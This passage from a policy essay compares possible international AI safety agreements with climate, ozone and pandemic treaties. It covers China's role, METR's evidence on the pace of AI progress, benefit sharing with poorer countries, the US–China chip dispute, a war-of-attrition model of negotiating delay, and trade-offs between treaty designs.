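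But the main proposals for AI don't exempt China. If duties followed technological capacity, as the World Internet Conference report suggests, China would have some of the heaviest. The exempt countries would be those without frontier companies, and exempting them would put the two leaders at little disadvantage unless developers moved there. Rules that bind a company wherever it operates would reduce that risk. Perlo's account also gives too much weight to Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, because the Senate would probably have rejected the treaty anyway over the cost of the American target.

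*Notes from the other existential risk*, written from within the climate movement, warns against assuming that China will always obstruct. Many campaigners saw China as a wrecker after Copenhagen, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The warning is fair, though solar panels are also a profitable export, and AI safety has no comparable export yet. China's record on clean energy shows that a government may do more than it will promise in a treaty, but that record is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on a technology it considers important to its security.

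*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in the Harvard International Review, raises the possibility that the largest contributors to AI risk will stay out of a binding treaty, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto. The alternative, a Paris-style agreement in which countries choose their own pledges, would suit AI less well than it suits climate change, because one developer that ignores a safety standard could cause a disaster by itself, while a country that misses its emissions target adds slightly to the warming.

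### What a lost year means

Perlo stresses that climate negotiators needed 21 yearly conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and doubts that AI negotiators have that much time. Disputes over shares account for only part of those two decades, but even a few years' delay could be serious if AI improves fast enough.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in developing AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months.

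The table converts earlier treaty delays into AI progress at that pace. It assumes that the pace stays constant, which nobody can know.

| Delay | Length | Years of progress at the 2024–25 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Agreement since its adoption | 1.5 years | 3 (2 to 4.5) |
| Kyoto after the Marrakesh rules | About 3 years | 6 (4 to 9) |
| Copenhagen to Paris | 6 years | 12 (8 to 18) |
| Industrial states' absence from the Law of the Sea convention | About 12 years | 24 (16 to 36) |

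During a dispute as long as the one over vaccines, developers would thus make about three years' worth of progress at their 2024 and 2025 pace. A new generation of models would have replaced the one negotiators had in mind at the start. Negotiators might not be able to agree on how capable the new models were, because these abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in a METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

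The evidence has clear weaknesses. It covers one company, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than benchmarks. He finds that the length of research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted.

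Both findings could be true, since a model can improve quickly on tidy tasks and slowly on untidy ones. If Naam is right, governments have more time than the table suggests. But he doesn't claim that progress has stopped, and six years would be a long wait even if he is right.

Waiting may also be less useful than it was for the climate. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that most shared problems become easier to solve once the damage is visible, because everyone can then see the value of cooperation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of work, would offer an enormous prize to whoever cheated, and act65 thinks the usual shift toward cooperation would come too slowly or not at all. The argument seems too strong for ordinary accidents, which can frighten governments into acting, but it is more convincing about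 a lead in AI that cannot be reversed.

The speed of AI development also helps negotiators in one respect. Fearon's model implies that states bargain hardest over terms they expect to last. A rule written for this year's AI systems may be useless in three years, so governments have less reason to bargain hard over each clause. They could therefore agree on terms that expire after two years.

### What outsiders could ask for

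The climate warning fits AI fairly well on the problem of open-ended demands. Climate finance has no natural limit, and the benefits of AI are even harder to estimate, so donors who agreed to give a "fair share" of them could not know how much they were promising.

Access to finished models is a much smaller request. Developers spend heavily to train a model once, but each use after that costs comparatively little. Global Times reports prices of $3.96 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word, and a million of them make roughly 750,000 words. If 100 million people in poor countries each received that much text in a year, it would cost about $400 million with the cheaper model and $2 billion with the more expensive one. The text users send in would cost extra, but the total would be far below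 the $300 billion a year agreed in Baku.

These sums would not satisfy governments that want their own AI industries. A chip being used in Nairobi can't also be used in California, so sharing computing power costs the donor nearly as much as building it. A deal to give countries access to AI could be cheap, but a deal to give them their own computing capacity might not be. The Oxford Martin paper also doubts that developing countries can justify waiting for promised abundance while others write the rules and take the early gains.

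Poor countries can complain about unequal wealth from AI, or about companies that trained models on their citizens' writing, but they can't yet point to accumulated harm like that from past emissions. So AI talks don't yet involve the kind of claim that rich governments resisted longest in climate talks.

AI safety talks may yet face disputes over compensation. If a model built in California or Hangzhou caused a disaster in Lagos, the victims would ask who owed them compensation. Governments could agree on rules for such claims before anyone knows who will have to pay, as the nuclear states did with their 1963 compensation convention. Waiting until after an accident would make AI negotiations more like the climate talks.

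Emission limits would have affected power stations, farms and factories in every country, and poor countries feared losing the cheap coal that had made others rich. Limits on the largest AI training runs, by contrast, would fall mainly on a few companies in the United States and China. A country without such companies would give up little today, so it has a weaker claim to compensation.

Such a country may still fear that limits would stop it from catching up later. The November chip rule gives some grounds for this fear, because it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian company that wants advanced chips for a data centre in Brazil may need a licence when an American competitor does not. The rule is a security measure against China, but a safety agreement enforced in the same way would put part of the burden on countries that had built nothing dangerous.

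### Dangerous gifts and the dispute over chips

A donor that pays for a wind farm or a CFC-free factory reduces the environmental danger, but sharing AI can increase the danger from AI, because the same model that helps a hospital may help someone design a weapon.

Sharing only safety work avoids part of the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms among the things developers can share without making models much more capable. But it also describes a "safety-capability paradox". Research on making a model reliable, or on understanding how it works, can also make it more powerful, so the most valuable safety research may be the hardest to share.

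This makes a donor's motives difficult to judge. A government that withholds a model may fear misuse, or it may want to protect its companies. Climate donors could plead a lack of money, but they could rarely claim that a technology such as solar panels was too dangerous to share. Agreed rules on which AI systems are safe to share would help if recipients took part in writing them.

The hardest distributive dispute may be one that doesn't involve poor countries, over US limits on the chips that China can buy. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's better Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

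China threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and it has leverage because American manufacturers need gallium, germanium and antimony. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting these materials to the United States expires in late November.

The United States and China could compromise over which chips China may buy and when, just as they could split a sum of money. But each cares mainly about its lead over the other, so any gain China makes from a compromise is a loss for the United States. The dispute is therefore closer to the old one over country lists in the climate talks than to the bargaining over money in Baku. It also differs from disputes over aid, because neither country is poor and neither would accept cash for falling behind.

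So far the US and China have kept chip limits separate from AI safety. In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting he said that the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip limits.

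This separation has worked for promises that don't change who is ahead. It would be much harder to maintain for a limit on the computing power used in training. If the limit were the same for both countries, the United States couldn't make full use of its larger stock of chips. If it froze both countries at their current levels, China would be agreeing to stay behind. In 1946, the Soviet Union suspected that the Baruch Plan would keep it behind in roughly the same way.

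The rivalry between the US and China also affects what poorer countries can get. China's World AI Cooperation Organization grew from 29 signatories to 38 within a month of its founding, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Washington was meanwhile drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. This competition may bring a country chips or training faster than a treaty would, but suppliers will find it harder to insist on safety conditions.

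### An example with invented numbers

The war-of-attrition model gives a rough idea of how an agreement's design affects the wait. In the cases below, the winner ends up better off by T and each side loses c per year of waiting, so the average wait is T/(2c) years.

All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose each side loses $10 billion a year without an agreement, through accidents, cyberattacks and the expense of racing.

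| Agreement | What the two sides dispute | T | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, no transfer | No payment | $0 | None from this cause |
| Two states and a single fund for other countries | Which state pays the $4 billion | $4 billion | 0.2 years, or about ten weeks |
| 190 states and yearly payments without an end date | Whether rich states pay poor ones $10 billion a year | $200 billion | 10 years |

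The $200 billion is the present value of $10 billion a year forever at a 5% discount rate (10 ÷ 0.05). The chance of settling that deal within two years is less than one in five. The chance that the deal with the single fund would still be unsettled after a year is less than one in a hundred.

The average wait is ten years mostly because the $10 billion a year has no end date. If it stopped after three years, it would be worth about $27 billion, and the average wait would fall to 1.4 years. The formula leaves out the number of states because the model groups all rich states into one side and all poor states into the other. But 190 governments could form many factions, and under a consensus rule some could hold out alone. So the wait could be longer than ten years, or shorter if the treaty can take effect without every government.

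The zero in the top row is also optimistic. Suppose the two states have to settle whether the United States will relax its chip limits, and the answer is worth $100 billion to each. The average wait for an agreement would then be 100 ÷ 20, or five years, which is 25 times as long as the delay from the dispute over the fund for poor countries.

The results also depend heavily on how much governments feel they lose by waiting, c. If leaders think the danger is remote and c is only $1 billion, every wait is ten times as long. The fund takes two years to settle and the open-ended deal takes a century. No real negotiation would last a century, since the parties would drop the demand or sign without some of the members. Faster AI progress would shorten the wait if it frightened the negotiating governments, but not if the victims lived in other countries.

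### What each design would cost

Governments could keep safety and benefit sharing on separate tracks, as they mostly do now, so that a dispute on one need not stop the other. The United States and China discuss incidents with each other, while China's cooperation organisation concentrates on building capacity in the Global South. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China became the first of the organisation's 38 founding members to approve its agreement.

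Negotiating safety rules and aid on separate tracks is hard on countries that have only their consent to the rules to bargain with. Once the rules exist, that consent is worth less, and the poor record of voluntary aid gives these countries little reason to rely on the aid track. Separate tracks do little harm to compliance while the rules bind only frontier developers. The harm grows when the rules depend on other countries' help, such as reporting smuggled chips or unsafe data centres, because a country that got nothing has little reason to look for them.

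A small group could start alone and create a fund later. The Montreal Protocol's fund, for example, came three years after the original treaty. An AI group can also form quickly if its members already trust one another. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on 15 November to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings".

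That group is a security coalition, so it is a poor model for a safety agreement, which would need China more than it would need any of the nine partners. Leaving out a frontier rival would tempt the members to relax their own rules. The fairness problem is that later members must accept rules they did not help to write, and the fund may never arrive. The founders could reduce this risk by writing an amount and a date into the first text, which would be much stronger than promising future talks. The London meeting of 1990 did this when it promised $80 million more once further countries joined.

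Paying countries for specific actions, as the ozone fund did, has the best record of compliance. For AI, a fund could pay a country to inspect its large data centres, keep a register of advanced chips or host a testing laboratory. If the inspections stopped, the fund would withhold the next payment. Donors could estimate the cost, and recipients would depend less on donors' generosity because they would be paid for work.

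Tying payments to data centre inspections would leave out many poor countries. Malaysia has data centres to inspect, but Chad has few or none, so it would receive little even though an AI accident could harm it too. Payments can also encourage what they are meant to control, if a government approves another data centre partly for the inspection money. Some important acts are also hard to verify, such as guarding a model's weights against copying.

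Negotiators could also finish the safety rules and defer the sharing terms to an annex. If states could not sign until the annex was finished, as with the Pandemic Agreement, the safety rules would be delayed too. If states could sign earlier, the poorer ones might wait indefinitely for the sharing terms.

A time limit might be a workable compromise. The safety rules could apply from the start but lapse after, say, two years unless the parties had adopted the annex. Poorer states would keep some leverage, and the rules would be in force while the parties negotiated the annex. But compliance would become uncertain as the deadline approached. A frontier state that had come to dislike the rules could end them by blocking the annex, then blame the lapse on the dispute over money.
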